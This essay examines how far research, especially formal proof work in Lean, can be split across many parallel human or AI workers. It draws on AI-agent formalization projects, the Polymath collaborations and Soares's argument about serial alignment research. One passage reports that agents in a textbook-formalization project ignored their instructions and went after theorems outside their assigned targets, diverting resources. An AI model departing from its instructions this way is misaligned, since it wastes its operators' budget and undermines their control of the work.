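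Astra proved #548 and #571 only in the additional attempts, but it isn't clear whether repetition or larger budgets made the difference. The test software initially underestimated Astra's prices, so its failed attempts in the fixed-budget run had actually cost $545 to $572 each. The later proof of #548 cost $363, so the earlier attempt had a large enough budget and may have failed by chance. The proof of #571 cost $617, more than any of those failed attempts. Astra also disproved #1 during the fixed-budget run, but the official score excludes it because the attempt cost $405 once the pricing error was corrected.

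Three attempts are too few to estimate the success rate for any one conjecture precisely. If one of the three succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

Taken together, the 172 failures suggest that Astra's average success rate on those 56 conjectures was below about 2% per attempt, but they don't show that the conjectures were out of reach. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 172 would still fail about 18% of the time. At that rate, 300 attempts at each conjecture would solve about 53 of the 56 and cost about $5 million, at $300 per attempt. If most of the success rates are close to zero, the same spending would solve very few of them.

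All five results, including the disproofs, required a general argument. Problem 74 was whether certain infinite graphs exist no matter how strict a particular condition is. Astra showed that none exist once the condition is strict enough, so there was no single graph for a computer to inspect, though Lean could still check the argument.

These solutions also suggest that a problem can stay open for decades without needing a long proof. Problem 548 is the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture that a graph with enough edges must contain every tree of a given size. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's proof as "surprisingly short and elegant".

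### Two famous counterexamples

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more such pairs than it allows. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

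The result is a construction, but expert mathematicians had to check it. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so measuring distances in one arrangement can't refute it. OpenAI announced in August that its model Astra had shown that non-sofic groups exist, and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists this among ten results by the model. It is similarly hard to check, because showing that a group is non-sofic takes a proof.

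The Jacobian conjecture comes much closer to an ideal search problem. It concerns polynomial formulas that turn one set of coordinates into another. A determinant calculated from the formulas measures how they stretch space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the change. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. A computer can confirm such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and checking that two different points end up in the same place.

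Even with such an easy check, trying formulas at random would have been hopeless. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² combinations. A person or a model has to find a way to narrow the search before a large number of attempts becomes useful.

Neither Quanta Magazine's article nor Adamczewski and Bloom's note gives the number of attempts behind these two results. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". An announcement would look the same whether the first attempt succeeded or only one in 10,000 did, but the two cases have very different implications for how much parallel attempts help.

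### Finding the right statement

Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture counts the ways to order a graph's vertices and mark one that shares an edge with the first. Counting these in two ways, with a fairly short induction, proves the conjecture. Much of the difficulty was probably in deciding what to count.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has made a similar point about his own research. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as writing that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A lemma is an intermediate result used to prove a larger one. When the conjecture is fixed, separate attempts can try different lemmas, and Lean will accept the final proof only if the lemmas lead to the required conclusion. But Litt describes his work as looking for the most basic situation that mathematicians don't yet understand. Somebody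 has to find that situation and state a question about it before there is a conjecture for many provers to attempt.

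## Splitting a proof into parts that can be proved in parallel

Once mathematicians know which intermediate results a proof needs, they can divide the work of proving them. In formal mathematics they usually do this with a blueprint, a plan that states every lemma exactly and includes a dependency graph showing which lemmas each proof uses. The theorem needs all of its lemmas, so each lemma is a separate part of the work, although several workers may also independently attempt the same difficult lemma.

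### How a blueprint works

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online platform where people and AI agents share such plans. One of its examples is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. He showed that if someone marks more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, some marked corner has at least √n marked neighbours. On an ordinary cube, any five of the eight corners include one that is next to at least two of the others.

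A blueprint for this theorem takes four steps:

1. State each lemma exactly. Huang's argument uses a matrix, a table of numbers that records which corners are neighbours. One lemma gives the matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that measure how it stretches space: half are √n and half are −√n. Another, Cauchy's interlace theorem, limits how much eigenvalues can change when someone deletes rows and the matching columns. A third says that no eigenvalue of such a matrix is larger than the greatest number of neighbours that any corner has.
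2. Leave the proofs blank. The author writes "sorry", Lean's placeholder, where each lemma's proof should go.
3. Prove the theorem from the lemmas. Deleting the rows and columns of the unmarked corners leaves a smaller matrix. By the eigenvalue lemma and Cauchy's theorem, this matrix still has an eigenvalue of at least √n, so some marked corner has at least √n marked neighbours. Lean checks the argument and confirms that the theorem is true if the lemmas are.
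4. Hand out the lemmas. A worker who finds one too hard can treat it as a new theorem and split it in the same way.

The worker who proves Cauchy's theorem and the worker who uses it need to share only its statement. The first doesn't need to know about cubes, and the second doesn't need to know the proof. If the statement were only that the eigenvalues "don't change much", one worker might prove less than the other was relying on, and they would have to discuss it. Lean accepts only a proof of the exact statement, so the pieces fit together. As long as the statements are right, any number of workers can prove their parts without talking to each other.

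On Prove2Me, nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so work that relies on it stays valid. Chen and colleagues contrast this with having agents fill in missing proofs in a shared set of files. There, a change to one file forces Lean to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents working on the same files get in each other's way.

Mathematicians split proofs this way before AI agents could do much of the work. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits the blueprint method to Patrick Massot in 2020 and lists several large community projects, including the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers spent about 18 months formalizing a theorem by Peter Scholze. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the lead mathematician to a program manager who sets out the structure while people around the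 world, often strangers to each other, fill in the missing parts.

### How much time a blueprint can save

Suppose a blueprint has 200 lemmas that take five hours each, or 1,000 hours in total, and the longest chain of lemmas that must be proved in order contains ten, or 50 hours of work. With n workers, the job takes at least 1,000/n hours, and it can't take less than 50.

With n workers, the proof also takes at most 1,000/n + 50 hours, if workers start on any lemma that is ready and lose no time to coordination. While all n workers are busy, they complete n hours of work every hour, so they can all be busy for at most 1,000/n hours. Whenever someone is idle, every lemma that is ready already has a worker, so the longest remaining chain of dependent lemmas is getting shorter. That chain starts at 50 hours, so there can be idle workers for at most 50 hours.

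| Workers | Shortest possible time (hours) | Longest necessary time (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 150 | 6.7 to 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 100 | 10 to 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 16.7 to 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 51 | 19.6 to 20 |

Beyond 20 workers, which is 1,000 divided by 50, the chain matters more than the number of workers.

Formal proofs can avoid much of this chain because a worker can use a lemma that nobody has proved yet. If all 200 statements are fixed at the start, 200 workers can begin together and finish in five hours, even though the lemmas build on each other ten deep. But if one of the lower lemmas turns out to be false, the proofs that use it may be worthless. LeanMarathon, Zhang and colleagues' system, avoids this by starting on a lemma only after proving the ones it relies on. Other systems attempt all the lemmas at once.

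Some waiting is unavoidable. Workers can't state a lemma exactly until the objects in it are defined, and they often have to try proving a lemma before they find out that it needs splitting.

### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

Showing that many workers can use a blueprint to formalize a known proof in parallel doesn't show that they can find an unknown proof the same way. The largest test so far, Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, is evidence almost entirely about known proofs. The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so they didn't have to repeat his seven-year search for a proof.

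Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run that started early on 7 August and ended at 10 p.m. on 17 August. Dozens of Claude agents wrote statements, checked each other's statements and proved them. People sometimes told the agents what to work on first, but wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, which the agents produced at an average rate of about one every half minute. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

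Anthropic puts the total at about six billion output tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without stopping would take 694 days to produce that many, 63 times as long as the actual run. This is only a rough guide to the speed-up, because one agent might have needed a different number of tokens.

Claude's earlier attempts at the theorem had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, adds that the agents duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof came from these attempts, not counting automatically generated lines.

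The successful run kept a single dependency graph of all the statements on Prove2Me. Agents used it to choose what to prove next, so they didn't have to remember the whole project. Lean also ran faster because the platform stores statements and proofs in separate files. Agents could search plain-language descriptions of the theorems and reuse a result instead of proving it again.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from the people who built the tools. Tianyi Peng, who started the project at Anthropic, also leads the Columbia group. When Anthropic adopted the platform, it also changed the software that ran the agents, and it doesn't report a run that differed only in the graph.

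The timeline shows that agents worked on results before the results they depended on had been proved. By the ninth day, for example, they had completed all 16 steps of one part of the argument, but that part still depended on a single unproved basic result. Two of the deepest parts of Wiles's proof remained unfinished until the end. Within seconds of an agent proving the last open statement, the platform marked everything that relied on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

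The agents were bad at predicting how long a step would take, even though they were following a known proof. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish proving a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished that evening. They expected another step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof from a few days earlier already contained the hard part. Such poor estimates make it difficult to tell which chain of lemmas will take longest and put the most effort there.

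Working separately also had a drawback, because the agents avoided waiting for each other partly by doing the same small jobs many times. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines in those files were copies, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 of the files.

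Prove2Me checks each proof on the assumption that the lemmas it uses are true. In principle, two lemmas could therefore both pass by assuming each other. The team ruled this out by building the entire proof as one Lean project afterwards, and two outside checking tools also accepted it.

### Thirty thousand agents and one textbook

Five months earlier, *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) reported a similar project without a dependency graph. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics. In a week they wrote 130,000 lines of Lean and completed all 340 definitions and theorems the team had chosen as targets. The team estimates the cost at about $100,000.

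The 30,000 agents in this project were separate runs over the whole week, and nearly half of them only reviewed other agents' work. Of the remaining 16,400 or so, 3,490 ended by adding a change to the shared code. Another 4,668 ended because their tasks depended on unfinished work. The software put those tasks back in the queue, where a new agent could get stuck for the same reason.

All changes had to pass through a single queue that merged them one at a time, which was the serial part of the work in Amdahl's formula. By the time a change reached the front, it might no longer fit the current code, so its author had to revise it and wait again. Some agents gave up and filed a report of the problem. The software then started more agents to deal with the reports, which made the queue even longer.

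Gloeckle and colleagues believe that, with the same model, better software could cut the cost to between a tenth and a third of its current level, but they haven't tested this estimate. One of their proposals is to launch agents in the order given by a graph of which tasks depend on which.

Inexact coordination also led to duplicate and incorrect definitions. Agents working on three chapters each wrote a separate definition of the same kind of partition. The definitions were equivalent, so later agents could replace two of them with a shared version and prove the third equivalent to it, but this was extra work. In a harder case, agents wrote two definitions of an operation called the Bender–Knuth involution, and both were wrong in different ways. Other agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong definitions and found counterexamples to the rest. They reported the problem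 repeatedly, but none could see how to fix it across the whole project.

Lean couldn't have prevented this, because a wrong definition can still be valid Lean. Prove2Me tries to prevent it by having a person check the main definitions and a list of milestone lemmas before the agents start. Chen and colleagues warn that without such a list, agents may state the same lemma in incompatible ways and be unable to use each other's proofs.

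Six agents on Prove2Me later formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in machine learning, in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines using two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400. This looks much more efficient than the combinatorics project, but the agents used newer models, the books differ, and a flat-rate subscription may cost less than the computing it provides. Chen and colleagues say their data can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the models.

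### When the plan is wrong

A blueprint that Lean accepts can still be useless. Lean confirms that the lemmas imply the theorem, but one of them may be false, and a false lemma can imply anything. A lemma may also be true but as hard to prove as the theorem itself, in which case splitting the proof hasn't made the problem easier.

In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name on 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The system writes a blueprint and attempts all of its lemmas in parallel. If an attempt fails, the AI prover either disproves the lemma or reports where it got stuck. Another AI model then rewrites the blueprint, keeping the lemmas that already have proofs, and the next round begins.

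For one problem, the blueprint included the claim that a function from whole numbers to whole numbers must be a power function, such as n², if it never decreases and always satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b). The prover found a counterexample, the function that is always zero. The next blueprint excluded it by adding the condition f(1) = 1. In another case, a lemma about polynomials was true but too hard to prove in one go. The prover suggested splitting it into cases, and it proved all the new lemmas in the next round.

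Most of the proofs needed such repairs. The first blueprint led to a proof for 200 of the 672 problems, and up to 16 revisions raised the total to 508. The system disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 problems. It can prove the lemmas within a round in parallel, but each revision depends on the failures in the round before. A problem that needs all 16 revisions therefore takes 17 rounds of proving, however many workers are available.

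Chung and colleagues also compared this method with independent attempts. They gave the same language model access to Lean and 32 attempts at each of 200 of the problems, and it solved 54.5% of them at least once. Goedel-Architect solved 76% with one blueprint and up to eight revisions, and needed far fewer tokens to reach a given success rate. On easier school-level problems, the model solved 97.1% with 32 attempts at each, so a blueprint could add little.

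LeanMarathon tries to find mistakes early. An AI reviewer first checks that the main Lean statements match the theorems in the source paper. Before trying to prove a lemma, a worker checks for a missing condition and tests simple cases. One worker put particular values into a proposed estimate and got 1 ≤ 0, which showed that the estimate was false. A worker that finds a mistake files a report and can't change the statement itself, because other workers may be relying on it. After the round, a separate agent repairs the smallest connected part of the blueprint that the mistake affects.

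Reviews of this kind miss some errors. On the last day of the Fermat project, one Claude agent approved a false lemma because it reasoned about a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone relied on the lemma.

### Dividing along the wrong route

Repairing a failed lemma doesn't help if the whole approach is wrong. Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) object in *MAESTRO* that earlier systems respond only at the lemma that failed, even when the mistake is higher up in the plan. Such a system may keep any number of workers busy splitting lemmas into smaller ones until it runs out of budget, even though the plan could never have proved the theorem.

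Li and colleagues accept that a wide parallel search can sometimes get around this, but with much more work. A long proof needs many rounds of splitting, and the chance of making every choice correctly falls with each round. Suppose a proof requires ten correct choices in a row, each with a 50% chance of being right. A search that makes all ten before learning anything succeeds once in 1,024 times on average. A search that can detect each wrong choice before making the next needs about 20 tries in total, though these must run in sequence, while the 1,024 searches could all run at once. If each choice has only a 10% chance of being right, the numbers become ten billion searches and about 100 tries, and no realistic number of workers would make up the difference.

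This arithmetic favours learning from failures only if workers can tell which choice caused each failure. In Maestro, provers therefore report what they tried, what was missing and whether the route itself seems to be at fault. A coordinating agent reads all the reports and can discard a whole branch of the blueprint while keeping any proved lemmas that are still useful. If three branches fail because they need the same missing fact, the coordinator can add it once for all of them.

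Maestro also has an AI judge that rejects splits that produce several easy lemmas and one as hard as the original. If a worker splits a 100-hour lemma into ten one-hour lemmas and one that still takes 100 hours, the blueprint has more tasks for more workers but takes just as long to finish.

Maestro's coordinator handles each report as it arrives and gives the free worker something else to do. It avoids working in rounds because a round takes as long as its slowest worker. A short time limit would end rounds sooner but might stop a prover that was about to succeed.

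### Known proofs and unknown proofs

There is strong evidence that workers can formalize a known proof in parallel. They have formalized a very deep theorem and a whole textbook this way, and Lean has checked the results. LeanMarathon's seven theorems also count as known proofs, because the system started from research papers that contained proofs. Zhang and colleagues point out that this was harder than working from a textbook, since research proofs skip steps and may contain errors. The agents had to work out much of the dependency graph themselves.

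In the textbook project, agents sometimes ignored their instructions and tried to prove theorems that the book cited without proof. Gloeckle and colleagues write that this was often considerably harder than translating a proof from the book. For one such theorem, a formula for counting the ways to cover a board with dominoes, the agents began building a large and very incomplete theory, which took resources away from the real targets.

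Goedel-Architect received only the formal statement of each problem, so its 508 solutions are evidence that a system can find proofs by dividing the work. The evidence is limited because these are competition problems with short solutions, some of which the model may have seen in training. On three other sets of competition problems, the system left 12 unsolved when it worked from the formal statements alone. It solved nine of them when given an informal proof written by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after failing on each of the nine in four to 12 earlier runs. Some of the improvement may be luck, since only the unsolved problems were tried again, but the result suggests that the main obstacle was finding a good plan.

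Maestro provides better evidence about research mathematics. On the June 2026 edition of arXivLean, a benchmark of 48 research-level theorems, Maestro used Claude Opus 5 and proved 34 by itself. The same model working as an ordinary coding agent proved 19. Some of the gain may come from running more workers rather than from coordinating them well. The comparison also doesn't show how much sooner a larger group of workers would prove any one theorem.

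These were theorems, so a proof existed. For open problems, the closest evidence comes from the Google DeepMind agent that resolved 9 of 353 formal Erdős statements. Zhang and colleagues describe how several AI provers edited incomplete Lean proofs, passed smaller goals to another system and continued from the most promising versions. Some new results therefore involved splitting a proof into parts, but they don't show how much the splitting contributed compared with trying many different routes.

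DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) lists the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in number theory, among the platform's 186 open projects. Anyone with an AI agent can try to prove lemmas for it, and Lean will check the proofs. But nobody knows a set of lemmas that are each feasible to prove and together imply the conjecture, so there isn't yet a complete list of tasks to hand out.

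## Work that needs one sustained line of thought

Finding the right lemmas for a problem like the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture could take one person or a small group many years, and a thousand extra people might not shorten the search much. Some of the reasons come from the problem itself and would hold back any worker, while others come from the people or AI systems doing the work, and a different worker might not share them.

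### Where the waiting comes from

Work has to be done in order when each question depends on the answer to the last. In a treasure hunt, each clue leads to the next, so ten people following the clues are no faster than one. It isn't always obvious, though, whether the dependence is real. Players of twenty questions usually wait for each answer before choosing the next question, but they don't have to. If they number about a million possible objects in binary, twenty people can each ask about one digit at the same time and identify the object just as reliably. Even a treasure hunt can be split if there are enough people to search every possible hiding place at once.

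Researchers may also lack the concepts they need to divide a problem. They can still make independent attempts, and one of them may invent the missing concept, but the chance of that can be tiny. A prize of 100,000 gold marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908, drew 621 incorrect attempts in the first year, according to Anthropic. Wiles's proof relied on ideas that mathematicians developed decades later, so those attempts probably had almost no chance of success. The need for a new concept comes from the problem itself, although some researchers would take less time than others to invent it.

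Sometimes nobody can tell whether a line of work is succeeding until it is nearly finished. Suppose 100 teams try different approaches, each approach takes ten years, and only one works. If a test after one year could identify the right approach, the other 99 teams could stop, and the total would be 109 team-years. Without the test, it is 1,000. The answer takes ten years in both cases, but few funders could pay for 1,000 team-years. Better tools for checking the work can help, so the difficulty depends partly on those tools and partly on the problem.

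One mind may also need to hold the whole problem. This is mostly a limit of the workers. People share what they know slowly, so explaining a half-formed idea to a colleague can take longer than working out the next step alone. Copying an AI system along with its context avoids much of this explaining, but the copies then learn different things and have to communicate them to each other.

### Problems that seem to resist parallel computing

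Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this question. Adding a million numbers is easy to split. Half a million processors can add them in pairs, then keep adding the results in pairs, and finish after 20 rounds.

Conway's Game of Life seems much harder to split. It is a grid of cells that live or die at each step, depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. With enough processors, a computer can update every cell at once. But nobody knows a general method for predicting a cell's state after a million steps that is much faster than going through the steps in order.

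This problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem in P is P-complete if many processors working at once can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. If one P-complete problem could be solved in very few rounds, as the addition can, so could every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

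P-completeness is about the worst case. Many Game of Life patterns soon freeze or start to repeat, and anyone who notices this can skip ahead. P-completeness also doesn't rule out large speed-ups. On a grid of a million cells, a million processors could be up to a million times as fast as one, although they would still have to go through the steps in order.

These results describe how running time grows as the inputs to a well-defined problem get longer. They don't show that any research problem is serial, because a research problem is usually a single case that nobody knows how to solve. In principle, the search for a computer-checkable proof splits perfectly, since each worker could check one possible text. But the number of possible texts as long as Wiles's 129-page proof has more than 300,000 digits. Such research is serial only in the sense that no realistic number of workers could find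 the answer by checking every text instead of thinking.

### How Wiles repaired his proof

Wiles presented his proof in three days of lectures in June 1993. According to Anthropic's account, several mathematicians then began checking the argument, and after two months one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year trying to fix it, at first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded could repair the proof. He published it in May 1995.

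Some of these steps had to happen in order. Nobody could look for the gap before there was an argument to check, or repair it before somebody had found it. But several people could share the checking.

Wiles's repair of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best evidence here for the value of a single line of thought. He knew both his discarded approach and his later one well enough to see that one could make the other work. If two teams had each known only one approach, both might have stayed stuck. They might have noticed the connection by reading each other's reports, but only if the team with the discarded approach had described it in enough detail.

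Wiles's seven years of work before the lectures are weaker evidence because no comparable group was working on the same plan. His time therefore doesn't show how quickly a group could have done it. A colleague who read the argument as he developed it might have found the gap sooner.

### When a better theory predicts worse

Mathematicians agree on what a correct proof is, but a better scientific theory can do worse than its rival on the available tests for a long time. Terence Tao gives an example from astronomy in Patel's podcast interview *Terence Tao*.

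In Ptolemy's model, the Sun and planets moved around the Earth. Astronomers had been adjusting it for over a thousand years when Copernicus proposed putting the Sun at the centre. Tao says that Copernicus's model was simpler but much less accurate, and that it overtook Ptolemy's only after Kepler replaced its circular orbits with ellipses. Kepler did this 66 years after Copernicus published his model. Tao describes his interest in astronomy as amateur, and he may overstate the difference in accuracy. But his point holds as long as Copernicus's model wasn't clearly more accurate at first.

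If a thousand astronomers had each proposed a model in 1543, a judge who kept only the most accurate would have rejected Copernicus's, which led to Kepler's. Successive halving, which stops work on candidates with poor early scores, could also have dropped it.

Early success can also mislead. Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, was based on only six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a pattern in the planets' distances. It matched Uranus and Ceres when astronomers discovered them, but Neptune was far from the predicted position. A good fit to a few planets couldn't show that Kepler's law was part of a deep theory while Bode's pattern was a coincidence.

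Kepler's own work included a lot of trial and error. He first thought that the five Platonic solids, such as the cube, determined the spacing of the planets. Tycho Brahe's observations, which Tao says were ten times as precise as any before, showed that this theory was off by about 10%. Kepler then spent years trying other ideas. Patel compares him to a language model that tries random relationships until one fits the data.

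If the comparison is right, many people with Brahe's data could have divided Kepler's search among themselves. But they would still have had to wait decades for Brahe to collect the data, and more observers couldn't have sped up Saturn's 29-year orbit.

Tao also doubts that anyone can judge the importance of an idea when it first appears, because its importance depends partly on what other people later do with it. Deep learning, for example, was a niche area of AI for a long time before it produced impressive results. A faster test wouldn't remove this delay, since some of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

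### Ten new proofs or ten revisions

In the same interview, Tao said that AI tools tended to solve a problem in one leap or fail, and were bad at building on partial progress. Yang and colleagues used their 398 theorems from theoretical computer science to compare ten independent attempts at each proof with one proof that the model revised over ten rounds, using comments from an AI critic. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, proved 13.8% of the theorems with independent attempts and 18.8% with revision. Revision also did better for the other seven GPT and Claude Opus configurations. Claude Fable 5 did better with independent attempts, by 14.6% to 9.3% at one effort setting and 11.3% to 9.5% at another. It wrote more than twice as many tokens per independent attempt as any other model, so it may already have been revising its work before submitting it. The scoring favoured independent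 attempts, because a theorem counted as proved if any of the ten was correct, and the model didn't have to pick the right one. Independent attempts can also all run at once, while each revision has to wait for the one before.

### Soares's argument about AI safety

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) applies the distinction between serial and parallel work to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, was replying to researchers who said that their work made AI more capable but was still worthwhile because it helped alignment even more.

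His toy model assumes that aligning AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 are made up of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

If the four long pieces can run side by side, 40 people can finish the project in 25 years. Four of them take the long pieces, and the other 36 do five short pieces each. Adding more people doesn't save time. If AGI is 26 years away, they finish with a year to spare. Soares calls it "a death sentence" if research on capabilities brings AGI forward by two years, even if that research also completes all 900 years of the parallel work. The long pieces would still need another year when AGI arrives.

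How much losing two years matters depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. It doesn't change the outcome if AGI is 15 years away, when the project fails either way, or 40 years away, when it succeeds either way. For someone who thinks every date between 10 and 40 years from now is equally likely, losing two years lowers the chance of success from 50% to 43%.

The model also depends on having enough researchers. Twenty people would need 50 years, so they would fail if AGI were 40 years away. If capabilities research completed the parallel work for them but brought AGI forward by two years, they would succeed. Soares's argument therefore holds only if the serial work is the bottleneck, which he believes it is.

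He thinks that many people can easily observe the behaviour of AI systems in parallel, but that work requiring new concepts or a theory of how minds work is more serial. His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed a researcher to withdraw for several years.

Soares also argues that fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns the old methods and finds a better way to see the problem. If alignment needs three such changes, he doubts that researchers could make them in the few years that may remain after the first rough AGI, however many people join the field.

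These examples make it plausible that some research needs long serial pieces of work, but they don't show how long those pieces would be in alignment. The examples are also all successes, and they don't show whether a group could have been faster. General relativity took Einstein about eight years, well short of Soares's longer figure of 25 years. That figure reflects how slowly one generation of researchers replaces another, which is a limit of human workers. Developers can train a new AI model in months, although a model trained on the same papers may learn the same wrong concepts.

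### Replies to Soares

One reader of Soares's post replied that people are bad at reasoning from first principles and need experiments to correct them. In the toy model, if studying more advanced AI systems shortened each long piece from 25 years to 20, bringing AGI forward from 26 years to 24 would leave researchers with four years to spare instead of one. Kepler's work gives some support to both sides. Brahe's data showed him that his first theory was wrong, but he still needed years of thought to find the right one.

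Another reader pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, citing how quickly technology advances in wartime. Someone else answered that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve, but that many engineers can help develop a framework once researchers have one. This reply assumes engineers can't find the framework by building things and seeing what works, which is largely what the two sides disagree about.

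Prioritizing serial work also requires knowing which serial work matters. One reader argued that researchers may learn this only from the results of parallel work. In the toy model, starting four long pieces of work on time would not help if they were the wrong four.

One reader also asked whether building AGI involves long pieces of work that can't be split up and done in parallel. If it does, only progress on those pieces brings AGI closer, and parallel work on capabilities barely shortens the time available for alignment. The reader suspected that Soares expects AGI to need few or no such pieces. In that case, adding people speeds up capabilities but not the slowest part of alignment.

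Another reader suggested that alignment may not need a complete theory. A rougher "craft" might be good enough for AI systems at about human level, which could then help align more capable ones. This works only if researchers improve the craft before developers build each new system, so either AI capabilities must grow slowly enough or developers must agree to wait.

AI researchers might also shorten the serial work. If they think ten times as fast as people, they could get through 25 years of thinking in two and a half. They would save less if the work included training runs that nobody can speed up.

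### What extra people could do

A later question on the online forum LessWrong accepts Soares's premises for the sake of discussion and asks how alignment researchers could still work in parallel. In *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Brendan Long suggests relieving the main researcher of other tasks, such as cooking or searching for answers an expert could give directly. This leaves more hours for the serial work but doesn't reduce the number of hours it needs.

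Nathan Helm-Burger suggests setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams with different skills and expecting about 1% of them to succeed. At that rate, a hundred independent teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, but no team would finish any sooner. One commenter replies that this doesn't quite answer the question, because it means running many serial projects and hoping that one works. The commenter links the idea to another post by Soares, *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*.

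Helm-Burger also thinks that two researchers rarely make each other more productive on a new problem, because they need to see it in a similar way and get along well. From his experience in academia, he estimates that the chance of such a match between any two competent researchers interested in the topic is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. A group of ten has 45 possible pairs, so its chance of containing at least one good match would be between 4% and 20% if the pairs were independent. His estimate is one person's impression, and it may not apply to AI researchers because it describes how people work together.

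## How serial work is made parallel

Whether workers can split a problem depends partly on their tools. Lean, for example, lets mathematicians combine their lemmas without reading each other's proofs.

Researchers can reduce waiting in four main ways. They can agree on exact interfaces between parts, test each part separately against a reference, replace slow tests with simulators or small-scale proxies, or try every branch before knowing which one is right. Trammell calls tools for this purpose "parallelization technology".

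### Exact interfaces and the Polymath projects

An interface is what one worker has to know about another's part to use it. In a blueprint, it is the exact statement of a lemma. Gowers wanted something similar for the Polymath Project, the open collaboration he proposed in 2009. One of his rules, which Nielsen reproduces, was that technical work should ideally end in a short statement that others can use without understanding its proof. Gowers also hoped that every big idea would break down into a sequence of small ones, so that nobody would have to think very hard. But people would still need to have the small ideas one after another, so a crowd could only make each one come sooner.

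Terence Tao set a stricter condition. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, quotes his comment that a suitable problem should "generate a number of simpler sub-problems" that people can largely work on in parallel. The projects that followed had mixed results:

| Project | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | An elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, about patterns in large grids | Succeeded, with an outline after six weeks |
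| Polymath4 | A faster method for finding large primes without using chance | A modest partial result |
| Polymath5 | The Erdős discrepancy problem | Unsolved, but Tao used some of its arguments when he solved the problem in 2015 |
| Polymath7 | The "hot spots" conjecture for acute triangles | Stalled, though some ideas went into a later paper |
| Polymath8 | A smaller bound on gaps between primes | Lowered the bound from 70 million to 246, with help from a new method |

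Polymath1 gives Gowers some support, since he chose a problem that didn't obviously split. Polymath8 fits Tao's condition best. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and other mathematicians set out to lower that number. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' recollections, describes five groups working like a production line. Three improved Zhang's estimates of how primes are distributed. A fourth turned those estimates into a number called k, and the fifth turned k into a bound on the gap.

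These steps depend on each other, but all five groups could work at once because Zhang's proof already contained a version of every step. Each group could start from the existing values and update its result when another group improved theirs. After about three months, the bound had fallen to 4,680. The first draft of their paper had 163 pages, and no participant had needed to understand all of it during the research.

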